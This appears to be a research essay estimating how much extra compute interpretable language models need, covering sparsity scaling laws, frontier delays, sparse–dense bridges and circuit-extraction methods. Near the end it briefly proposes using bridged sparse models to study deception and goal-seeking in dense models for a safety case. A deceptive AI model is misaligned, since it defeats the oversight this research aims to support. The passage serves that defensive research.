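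When Frantar and colleagues plotted loss against nonzero weights on logarithmic axes, each level of sparsity gave a nearly parallel line. Sparsity therefore reduced the size-dependent part of the loss by about the same factor in small and large models. A language model with $N$ nonzero weights matched a dense one with $1.59N$ weights at 50% sparsity, $2.16N$ at 75% and $2.63N$ at 87.5%. The fitted law also came close to predicting the loss of a model with almost seven times as many nonzero weights as any in the fit. Frantar and colleagues found similar results in Rae and colleagues' 2021 experiments on Gopher, a DeepMind language model, where sparsity also helped each model size about equally.

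The law also gives an optimal sparsity, which rises with the amount of training. A developer who wants a finished model with a given number of nonzero weights can start with a larger network and prune more of it, but each training step then takes more compute, so a fixed budget covers less text. More text helps a lot early in training, so starting with a larger network works better when training is longer. For the language models, 50% sparsity became the best choice at less than three times the compute-optimal length of training for a dense model, assuming hardware that skips zeros, and at about 70 times that length on hardware that multiplies by them.

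Even very long training gives no performance reason to make a model as sparse as OpenAI's sparsest. On hardware that doesn't skip multiplications by zero, the fitted constants imply that the best density falls by only about 40% for each tenfold increase in compute. Lowering the best density from 50% to 0.1% would take more than a trillion times as much compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that a developer would choose such a low density only for interpretability.

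Jin and colleagues use a simpler law with no term for sparsity:

$$L = E + A\bar N^{-a} + BD^{-b}$$

In this law, $\bar N$ is the average number of nonzero weights over training, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the irreducible loss, and the other symbols are fitted constants. It covers models that began with 58 million to 468 million weights and ended with 0% to 80% sparsity. Its predictions were off by 0.016 nats on average, and by 0.03 nats at 60% sparsity. An error of 0.03 nats is equivalent to nearly 20% of the compute, by the power-law conversion with the exponent that Madsen and colleagues fitted. The law therefore rules out a large penalty at these densities but not a small one.

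Frantar and colleagues' pruning schedule provides a rough check on this simpler law. At 50%, 75% and 87.5% sparsity, their models averaged about 1.4, 2.1 and 3.6 times their final number of nonzero weights over training. If only the average mattered, they would match dense models of those relative sizes. They actually matched dense models 1.6, 2.2 and 2.6 times their final size, which is close to the prediction at 75% sparsity but well below it at 87.5%. Average size may therefore overstate how well models perform just beyond the 80% sparsity that Jin and colleagues tested.

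The June 2026 law from Wu and colleagues is the only one of the three that also covers repeated text. For text that the model sees once, it is

$$L = E + A\,F(S)\,N^{-a} + BD^{-b}, \qquad F(S) = (1-S)^{\epsilon} + PS^{\mu}.$$

$N$ again counts nonzero weights, and this number stays fixed because the models are sparse throughout training. The fitted values, from models with up to 93.75% sparsity, are $a = b = 0.327$, $\epsilon = -0.010$, $P = -0.27$ and $\mu = 0.85$. The factor $F(S)$ equals 1 for a dense model and falls to 0.77 at 93.75% sparsity. The formula is lowest at about 96% sparsity and then rises slightly.

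### Why these laws imply a constant multiplier

Suppose a sparse model with $N$ nonzero weights and a dense model with $M$ weights train on the same $D$ tokens. They reach the same loss when their size terms are equal:

$$A\,F(S)\,N^{-a} = AM^{-a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = F(S)^{-1/a}N.$$

If the hardware skips every zero, training takes $6ND$ FLOPs for the sparse model and $6MD$ for the dense one. The compute multiplier is the ratio:

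$$m = \frac{6ND}{6MD} = F(S)^{1/a}.$$

The model sizes and token counts cancel out, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. At 75% sparsity, $F(S)$ is 0.80 and the multiplier is about 0.50, so the sparse model needs about half as many useful operations as the dense one.

The result also holds when developers choose the best model size and amount of data for each compute budget $C$. Wu and colleagues show that, with or without sparsity, the optimal number of weights grows as $C^{b/(a+b)}$ and the optimal number of tokens as $C^{a/(a+b)}$. Sparsity changes only the balance between them. At 75% sparsity, the best model for any budget has about 29% fewer nonzero weights than the best dense model and trains on about 41% more tokens.

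The hardware penalty then multiplies the result. On hardware that multiplies by every zero, that penalty is $1/(1-S)$, so

$$m_{\text{executed}} = \frac{F(S)^{1/a}}{1-S}.$$

The same calculation works for Frantar and colleagues' law, with their sparsity term in place of $F(S)$. The table gives the dense size that $N$ nonzero weights can match and the resulting multiplier for executed operations. The last row extends both formulas far beyond the tested densities.

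| Sparsity | Dense match, Frantar and colleagues | Executed multiplier | Dense match, Wu and colleagues | Executed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.6N$ | 1.3 | $1.6N$ | 1.2 |
| 75% | $2.2N$ | 1.9 | $2.0N$ | 2.0 |
| 87.5% | $2.6N$ | 3.0 | $2.2N$ | 3.7 |
| 93.75% | Not tested | Not tested | $2.2N$ | 7.2 |
| 99.9%, extrapolated | $3.6N$ | about 280 | $2.0N$ | about 500 |

The two laws agree well at moderate sparsity, even though the teams used different architectures and training methods. At 99.9% sparsity, both give multipliers within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Gao and colleagues report. This match may be a coincidence, because the lowest density in either fit is more than 60 times the 0.1% density considered here. But it supports the view that most of the OpenAI penalty comes from multiplying by zeros.

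The benefit of adding more zero weights levels off because, as Gao and colleagues note, the information in the positions of the nonzero weights grows only with the logarithm of the total number of weights. When the density falls from one nonzero weight in 16 to one in 1,000, this information rises from 5.4 to about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight. It roughly doubles, while ordinary hardware executes more than sixty times as many operations.

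Whether a sparse model saves compute can depend on whether the hardware skips its zero weights. Jin and colleagues estimate that an 80%-sparse model with 14 billion final weights needs 31% less lifetime compute than a dense model with the same loss, including training and 100 trillion tokens of use. That estimate counts only operations on nonzero weights. The sparse model begins training with about 70 billion weights, and if the hardware multiplied by the zeros throughout training and use, the model would need about 2.6 times the dense model's lifetime compute.

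Regular patterns of zeros reduce the hardware penalty of sparsity but also its benefit. When Frantar and colleagues allowed only one nonzero weight in each group of four, a model with $N$ nonzero weights matched a dense model with $1.62N$ weights, compared with $2.16N$ when the zeros could fall anywhere.

### What would make the multiplier change?

The compute multiplier stays constant only if loss falls with size at the same rate in sparse and dense models. If a dense model's reducible loss fell with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.15}$ and an interpretable model's as $C^{-0.14}$, the multiplier would grow by a factor of about 1.6 for every thousandfold increase in the dense model's compute. The rates differ much more in a toy example from Liu and colleagues, where halving the loss takes twice the width if features overlap strongly but about 32 times the width if they overlap little.

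It would be worse still if a design could not represent some of the information needed for prediction. Its irreducible loss would then be higher than the dense model's, and the multiplier would grow without limit as the dense model's loss fell toward that higher level.

The density may also have to fall with scale, because at a fixed density each neuron gets more connections as the model gets wider. A neuron that reads from 2,048 channels at a density of 1% has about 20 incoming connections, and with ten times as many channels it has about 200. If people can understand neurons only when they have few connections, the wider model needs a density of 0.1% to keep the number near 20. On hardware that multiplies by zeros, this would increase the compute multiplier roughly tenfold, because the extra sparsity adds little capability per nonzero weight. A chip that skipped zeros efficiently could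 avoid most of the increase.

Repeated text also breaks the constant-multiplier result. In the law from Wu and colleagues, a model that goes through $U$ unique tokens once and then repeats them $R$ times learns as much as if it had seen

$$D' = U + U R^*(S)\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*(S)}\right)$$

fresh tokens. Here $R^*(S)$ is the constant that rises from 4.4 for dense models to 6.9 at 50% sparsity. After two passes through the text, the models have learned from the equivalent of 1.89 and 1.93 times the unique text, which is almost no difference. After sixteen passes, the figures are 5.3 and 7.1. Repetition therefore changes the multiplier in favour of moderately sparse models.

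At high sparsity, a different limit favours dense models. The law also gives diminishing returns to model size once a model is larger than the best size for a single pass through the text. However many weights are added, a dense model's effective size can never exceed about 12 times that best size. At 93.75% sparsity, the limit is about 4.6 times. These figures follow the paper's main text, but its appendix swaps the two constants for dense models. Wu and colleagues found that their predictions were least stable near the highest sparsities, so the exact limit there is uncertain.

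The fitted law predicts only a modest change with scale if developers choose the most compute-efficient sparsity for each amount of text. With 1.3 billion unique tokens, the best dense model would have 3.8 times as many weights as the sparse model that matches it, rising to 4.5 times with 130 billion. The most efficient sparsity would rise from about 60% to 70%. The predictions for 130 billion tokens involve models far bigger than any the team trained.

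### What do interpretable designs show?

The table compares evidence on how the compute multiplier changes with scale. The reported results include few direct measurements of the multiplier at more than one scale.

| Design | What the researchers increased | Trend in the multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate weight sparsity, fresh text | Nonzero weights and data | Roughly constant | Good, up to about 94% sparsity |
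| OpenAI's weight-sparse models | Mainly total weights | Unknown | No compute comparison with dense models across sizes |
| Sparse Transformer | Feed-forward width | Unknown | One depth, one residual-stream width and one amount of text |
| SoLU without LayerNorm | Model size | Widening | One design, possibly affected by poor scaling of activations |
| Monet | Model size, over three sizes | No clear trend | Benchmark scores only |
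| Concept module | Training compute | No sign of widening | Weak, because the fitted curves are imprecise |

Gao and colleagues found that wider models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. This doesn't show that the compute gap narrows, because wider models also take much more compute, and a dense model would improve with that extra compute too. To find the trend, the researchers would have to match sparse and dense models on loss at several sizes and compare their compute.

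The tests also use the same 20 simple tasks at every model size. A smaller circuit for closing a quotation is an improvement, but a more capable model also has abilities that a less capable model lacks, and the results don't show whether the circuits for those abilities stay small.

The OpenAI researchers say that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability "remains a challenge". This suggests that the compute needed for a given level of interpretability may rise with scale, but they don't report how quickly. The difficulty could also come from problems with their training method that a better optimiser would solve. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that the gap widens, and they don't show it narrowing or staying at a constant multiple.

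The Sparse Transformer comes closer to showing a constant penalty. Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss of each of their 35 models was almost exactly the product of a factor for width and a factor for the number of active neurons. Limiting active neurons therefore raised the loss by a similar percentage in narrow and wide layers. In their fitted formula, making a layer 2.3 times wider thus offsets a cut from 64 active neurons to 8, whatever the layer's original width.

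However, the experiment varied only the width of the feed-forward layers. The number of layers, the width of the residual stream and the amount of training text stayed the same, though all three would increase in a larger language model. A model that handled law, chemistry and computer code instead of children's stories might also need more than eight active neurons per layer to represent a passage. The experiment shows a stable trade-off within one small model family, which isn't enough to establish a trend with scale.

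Taken at face value, the exponents from Madsen and colleagues imply that the concept module's gap narrows, but the fits are too imprecise to distinguish a constant multiplier from one that changes slowly with scale.

The module's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows, because its list of concepts stays the same length. Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall from 4% at 8 billion parameters to less than 1% at frontier scale. This reduces the proportion of extra operations per token, but any effect of the module on how well the transformer learns could follow a different trend.

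### Why ordinary sparsity laws may not apply

The scaling laws for weight sparsity are the best evidence for a constant multiplier, but they come from models with much higher densities than OpenAI's interpretable models. The lowest densities in the fits are 6.25% (Wu and colleagues), 12.5% (Frantar and colleagues) and 20% (Jin and colleagues), compared with about 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models. At 0.1%, training may fail in ways that are rare when more weights remain. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse performance when they kept only one weight in 64, which they attribute to imperfect pruning and optimisation. If such problems worsened with model size, $F(S)$ would depend on size and the multiplier would not be constant.

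The laws also predict only loss. None of the three teams required neurons to have clear meanings or circuits to stay small, so training could put several features in the same neuron whenever this improved predictions. A larger model could keep the same density and multiplier while becoming harder to understand.

Compute-optimal training makes this more likely. With the exponents Wu and colleagues fitted, compute-optimal training on a hundred times the compute uses ten times as many nonzero weights and ten times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens generally made circuits larger. Developers might have to widen the model further to shrink the circuits again, and the scaling laws don't include the compute for that.

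The OpenAI models also have constraints that the laws don't cover, including sparse activations, narrow attention heads and a minimum number of connections per neuron. The effect of each could change with model size. By contrast, Jin and colleagues left the embeddings dense, and Wu and colleagues typically kept the first and last layers dense because those layers are sensitive to pruning.

A useful scaling law for interpretable models would need a measure of interpretability as well as loss. Researchers could fix an average circuit size, find the least compute needed to reach each of several target losses at that size, and compare it with the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. No published study has made these measurements.

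### Reasons to expect growth or shrinkage

The gap could grow because larger models learn rarer facts and skills, and the rarer the features, the more a model gains from letting them overlap. A design that prevents overlap loses that gain. In the example from Shi and colleagues, letting two features share one number reduces the error by a factor of 50 if each occurs once in 100 inputs. By the same formula, the factor is 500,000 if each occurs once in a million.

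Keeping those features separate could also require extreme width. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining overlap in their models might disappear if their width approached that of sparse autoencoders, which re-express a dense model's activations as a much larger set of rarely active features. Autoencoders can have millions of hidden units, whereas the OpenAI models have widths in the thousands. A network a thousand times wider has a million times as many possible weights, and ordinary hardware would still multiply by all of them even if nearly all were zero.

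Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be very large and complicated, and they acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description. If so, more compute might produce a model that has the right loss and density but that people still could not understand.

These arguments apply most strongly to designs that try to separate every feature. A concept module doesn't have to separate the features inside the transformer, which is one reason its penalty could stay small. With a fixed list of concepts, the module's share of parameters falls as the model grows, but it would stop falling if larger models needed proportionally longer lists to explain their additional knowledge.

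A shortage of text could narrow the gap for weight-sparse models. Wu and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of high-quality human text grows by about 3% a year, while the amount used in pretraining has grown about fourfold a year. Developers who repeat text more often would benefit from moderate sparsity. But the largest gain in data reuse comes at roughly 50% to 70% sparsity, so repeating text doesn't help much at the densities that produced OpenAI's simple circuits.

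A more promising way to narrow the gap is to combine weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, which Gao and colleagues propose as future work. Rare skills could then have their own connections, which would need no computation on tokens routed to other experts. The router would have to separate skills cleanly enough to keep the circuits small, and the experts would have to remain large enough to run efficiently on a GPU. Gao and colleagues report no results yet on how this approach's compute multiplier changes with scale.

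## Would anyone train such a model at the frontier?

If the compute multiplier stays the same as models grow, it translates directly into a delay. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics from a nonprofit research institute, says the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If two developers' budgets grow at that rate and one uses a design with multiplier $m$, that developer matches the other's dense models about

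$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln 5}$$

years late. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times for the yearly growth, which produces the ranges in the last column.

| Compute multiplier | Design with roughly this multiplier | Delay at fivefold growth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Concept module at 8 billion parameters, counting only added operations and labelling | 11 days | 10 to 13 days |
| 1.3 | Sparse Transformer's feed-forward layers, if training skipped every inactive neuron | 2 months | About 2 months |
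| 10 | Weight-sparse models, if better methods removed nine-tenths of the lowest estimated penalty | 1.4 years | 1.3 to 1.7 years |
| 100 | Weight-sparse models, lower end | 2.9 years | 2.6 to 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | Weight-sparse models, upper end | 4.3 years | 3.9 to 5.0 years |

The 11-day figure for the concept module holds only if the module doesn't reduce how much the transformer learns from the same compute, and nobody has measured whether it does at that size.

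The delays would be shorter if interpretable models also benefited from better training methods. If new methods doubled the value of each FLOP every year for both sparse and dense models, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, and the delay for weight-sparse models would fall to two years with a hundredfold penalty and three years with a thousandfold penalty. But training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, and according to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If effective compute grew at only that rate, the delays would be five years and seven and a half years.

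A developer could instead accept a weaker model. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, for xAI's Grok 4. With that budget, a weight-sparse model would be about as capable as a dense one trained on $5 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. Even the upper figure is a quarter of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Matching Grok 4 with an interpretable-by-design model would take $5 \times 10^{28}$ to $5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOPs. The largest data centre Epoch knows of has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of its peak speed, it would need 2.7 to 27 years to train the model.

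### The penalty on every answer

A developer spends any extra training compute once, but spends any extra inference compute every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training.

If better software reduced the inference penalty of a weight-sparse model from 100 times to 10 times, serving the same users would still take ten times as much inference compute, and the company would need 5.5 times as many chips overall. Epoch's median estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. 5.5 times that is 9.6 million, more than one and a half times what the five leading developers used together.

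The penalty would also affect research. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer planning a weight-sparse frontier model would have to run many of its experiments on weight-sparse models, and each would take longer or have to be smaller.

An inference penalty matters less for a task that doesn't get harder. Epoch reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If weight-sparse models got cheaper at the same rate, one that cost a hundred times as much to run as a dense model would fall to the dense model's current price in roughly eight months to two years. A company that sorts insurance claims with a model of fixed ability might therefore be able to afford a weight-sparse one fairly soon, even though such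 models would never catch up with dense ones at the frontier.

A concept module avoids most of this problem, because a developer can skip it whenever nobody needs an explanation.

### An interpretable model as capable as GPT-3

Gao and colleagues want to build a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, rather than a weight-sparse frontier model. They think transformers may learn the same recurring circuit patterns whether they are sparse or dense, small or large. If so, researchers could study those patterns in sparse models, where they are easy to see, and then look for them in frontier models. The evidence so far is that small sparse and dense models do poorly on the same tokens and the same long lists. We can't tell from this whether the patterns persist in a much larger model.

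GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. At 100 to 1,000 times that compute, a weight-sparse equivalent would take about $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs. The table compares this range with Epoch's estimates for published models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) |
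|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| **GPT-3-level sparse model, lower end** | $3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| **GPT-3-level sparse model, upper end** | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Grok-3 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ |

A large developer could afford this. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs to train, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the same price per FLOP, the sparse model would cost between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars. Based on the monthly training capacity that Lee (2025) gives in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data center at the time could train the sparse model in about two days to three weeks.

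Better training methods should reduce the compute needed. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas the usual rule is now about 20, so a smaller dense model trained on more text could match it with less compute. If sparse models benefited equally, their total compute would fall by the same proportion.

The harder problem is whether the method would still work at this size. If all the extra compute came from additional weights, the model would have 17.5 trillion to 175 trillion weights. At a density of 0.1%, at least 17.5 billion would be nonzero. Gao and colleagues already have difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so they would need to scale their method up several hundred times or more.

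### What would a developer accept?

Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" and consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model from scratch with their method. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs reject the common assumption that interpretability reduces capability. The two positions are compatible because the Guide Labs design explains much less of a model's computation than weight sparsity does.

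The penalty a developer would tolerate probably depends on whether the interpretable model is the product or a research tool. A three-year delay would be prohibitive for a product in a competitive market, but a hundredfold penalty can be acceptable for a research tool, because the model can be small and nobody has to serve it to millions of users. If half of OpenAI's end-of-2025 capacity went to research and ran at 40% of peak speed, the GPT-3-level model would occupy that half for one to ten days, or at most about 3% of a year's research compute. The company might plausibly use that much compute if it thought the results would help it find dangerous behaviour in its main models.

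Regulation could give companies more reason to use interpretable models in products. A rule that required every developer to use an interpretable design would remove much of the competitive disadvantage among the companies it covered. Those companies would still need just as many chips, and companies the rule didn't cover could still train dense models. A rule that only required developers to report which topics influenced an answer would be much easier to meet, since a concept module might be enough.

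Easier debugging could justify a small increase in training cost. Madsen and colleagues say that a developer can trace an unwanted output to a concept, find similar training data and correct the behaviour by steering, without retraining. A 5% surcharge on a $50 million training run is $2.5 million. Avoiding one full retraining would save twenty times that amount, provided the concept explanations identified the real cause.

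### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Most users could keep using the dense model if researchers had an interpretable counterpart to study. Gao and colleagues tried to build one by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connecting the two with "bridges".

Each bridge sits just before an attention or feed-forward component. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder is linear and converts them back.

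The sparse model learns ordinary next-token prediction, but three further losses push it to compute things in the same order as the dense model. One penalises errors in converting activations in either direction. The other two use hybrid runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other. Let $h_i^{d}$ be the dense model's activations before component $i$, $f_i$ the encoder there, and $S_{\geq i}$ the rest of the sparse model. The loss for runs that begin in the dense model is

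$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\; S_{\geq i}(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big),$$

where $y^{d}$ is the dense model's own prediction and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the sparse model computed the right answers by a different route, it would have trouble taking over halfway. Training covers only runs with a single switch, because a network with $L$ components has $2^L$ possible mixtures.

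To test the correspondence, the researchers chose a part of the sparse model that seemed to represent something recognisable. They measured how its activation differed between two kinds of prompt, converted that difference through a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. Both experiments used four-layer models:

- **Quotation marks.** The chosen channel registered whether a string began with a single or a double mark. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and shifted its activations towards the single-quote pattern. The probability of a single closing mark rose steeply.
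- **Colons.** In Python, a line such as `while True` needs a colon, but `return True` does not. The chosen channel was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. Shifting the dense model towards the `while` pattern on a line ending in `return True` made a colon more likely, though the effect was weaker.

These results are encouraging because a change the researchers understood in the sparse model had the expected effect in the dense one. But they don't show that the two models use the same circuit, since each experiment altered only one hand-picked channel.

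Gao and colleagues report no compute figure for bridges. Bridges remove the inference penalty for ordinary users, but someone still has to train a weight-sparse model that can imitate the dense one. For a frontier model, that would bring back most of the original training problem.

The researchers propose using a bridged sparse model to cover only a narrow set of texts, such as those related to deception, refusal or goal-seeking. It would need far less capacity than a model of all text, and they think it could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. They have not yet reported results. The main weakness is that a sparse model trained on known examples of deception might reveal nothing about a form of deception that those examples leave out.

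### Taking apart a trained model

Researchers can also avoid training a sparse model from scratch by rewriting the weights of a dense one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A sparse product can't reproduce $W$ exactly, so the method chooses the nonzero weights to minimise errors on a small sample of the model's activations. This favours accuracy in the directions that ordinary text uses.

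Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model they had trained sparsely from the start. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights in those matrices.

| Method | Training text | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition alone | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then adjustment of the nonzero weights | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
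| Sparse training from scratch | 2.88 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The adjusted decomposition needed about 140 times less text than training a sparse model from scratch, not counting the text used to train GPT-2. A developer who already has a dense model can reasonably ignore that earlier training. On two of four tasks, the two models gave about equally good circuits. On the other two, removing the circuit found in the model trained from scratch barely affected performance or improved it, so only the decomposition gave useful circuits.

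This doesn't show that decomposition can replace OpenAI's approach. At about 68% sparsity, the matrices are more than 300 times as dense as those in OpenAI's sparsest models, and it is far from clear that the loss would stay low if nearly all the remaining weights were removed. The adjustment step also trains the model to predict text, not to imitate the original GPT-2, so the model's lower loss doesn't prove that it computes answers the way GPT-2 does. Yan and colleagues tested the method on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix.

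*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes a model so that one chosen behaviour uses fewer connections between nodes, which are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. The procedure repeatedly removes the connections that seem least important, up to 30% at a time. It then trains a small low-rank adapter to reproduce the original model's predictions through the remaining connections. It undoes a cut if accuracy on the behaviour falls by more than five percentage points or if perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%.

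Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 2,000 training examples for each combination. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best existing method in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Repeating the search without changing the weights gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the improvement came from retraining.

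Smaller circuits allow much stricter tests. A computer can check all 8,192 subsets of a 13-connection circuit to see whether any smaller set would be enough, but it can't check every subset of 400 connections. Of 19 circuits small enough to test this way, 11 contained no unnecessary connections.

The condensed circuits only approximate the original model. The median KL divergence between their predictions and the original's was 0.215 nats, although in 10 of 11 cases they predicted the original's mistakes better than unmodified circuits of the same size did. Researchers also have to repeat the procedure for each behaviour, and it does not explain the computation inside any attention head or feed-forward layer. They could use it to investigate a known problem, but not to list everything a model can do.

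Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replace feed-forward layers with a Mixture of Decoders. The new layer contains tens of thousands of sublayers and uses a few of them on each token. All the sublayers share one output matrix $D$, and each rescales the output channels with its own row of a second matrix, $C$. The layer computes

$$y = (C^{\top}a) * (D^{\top}z),$$

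where $z$ holds the neurons' activations, $a$ holds the weights of the chosen sublayers and zeros for the rest, and $*$ multiplies matching entries. Because of this sharing, the layer can have 21,490 sublayers in GPT-2 without storing 21,490 full matrices.

The team trained replacement layers on 480 million tokens each, for models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, the models had a lower loss with these layers than with transcoders, an earlier kind of replacement that limits the number of active neurons. Individual units in both kinds of layer scored similarly on how well they matched recognisable topics.

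The replacement takes extra compute, despite the paper's title. In GPT-2, an original feed-forward layer needs about 4.7 million multiplications per token. The new layer needs roughly 4.5 times as many, because scoring all the sublayers adds another 16.5 million. A developer who used the new layers only for analysis could avoid the extra compute in ordinary use.

As with experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, a sublayer's label describes when it is active but not how it works. How the sublayer processes a passage still depends on a dense matrix applied to all 3,072 neurons.
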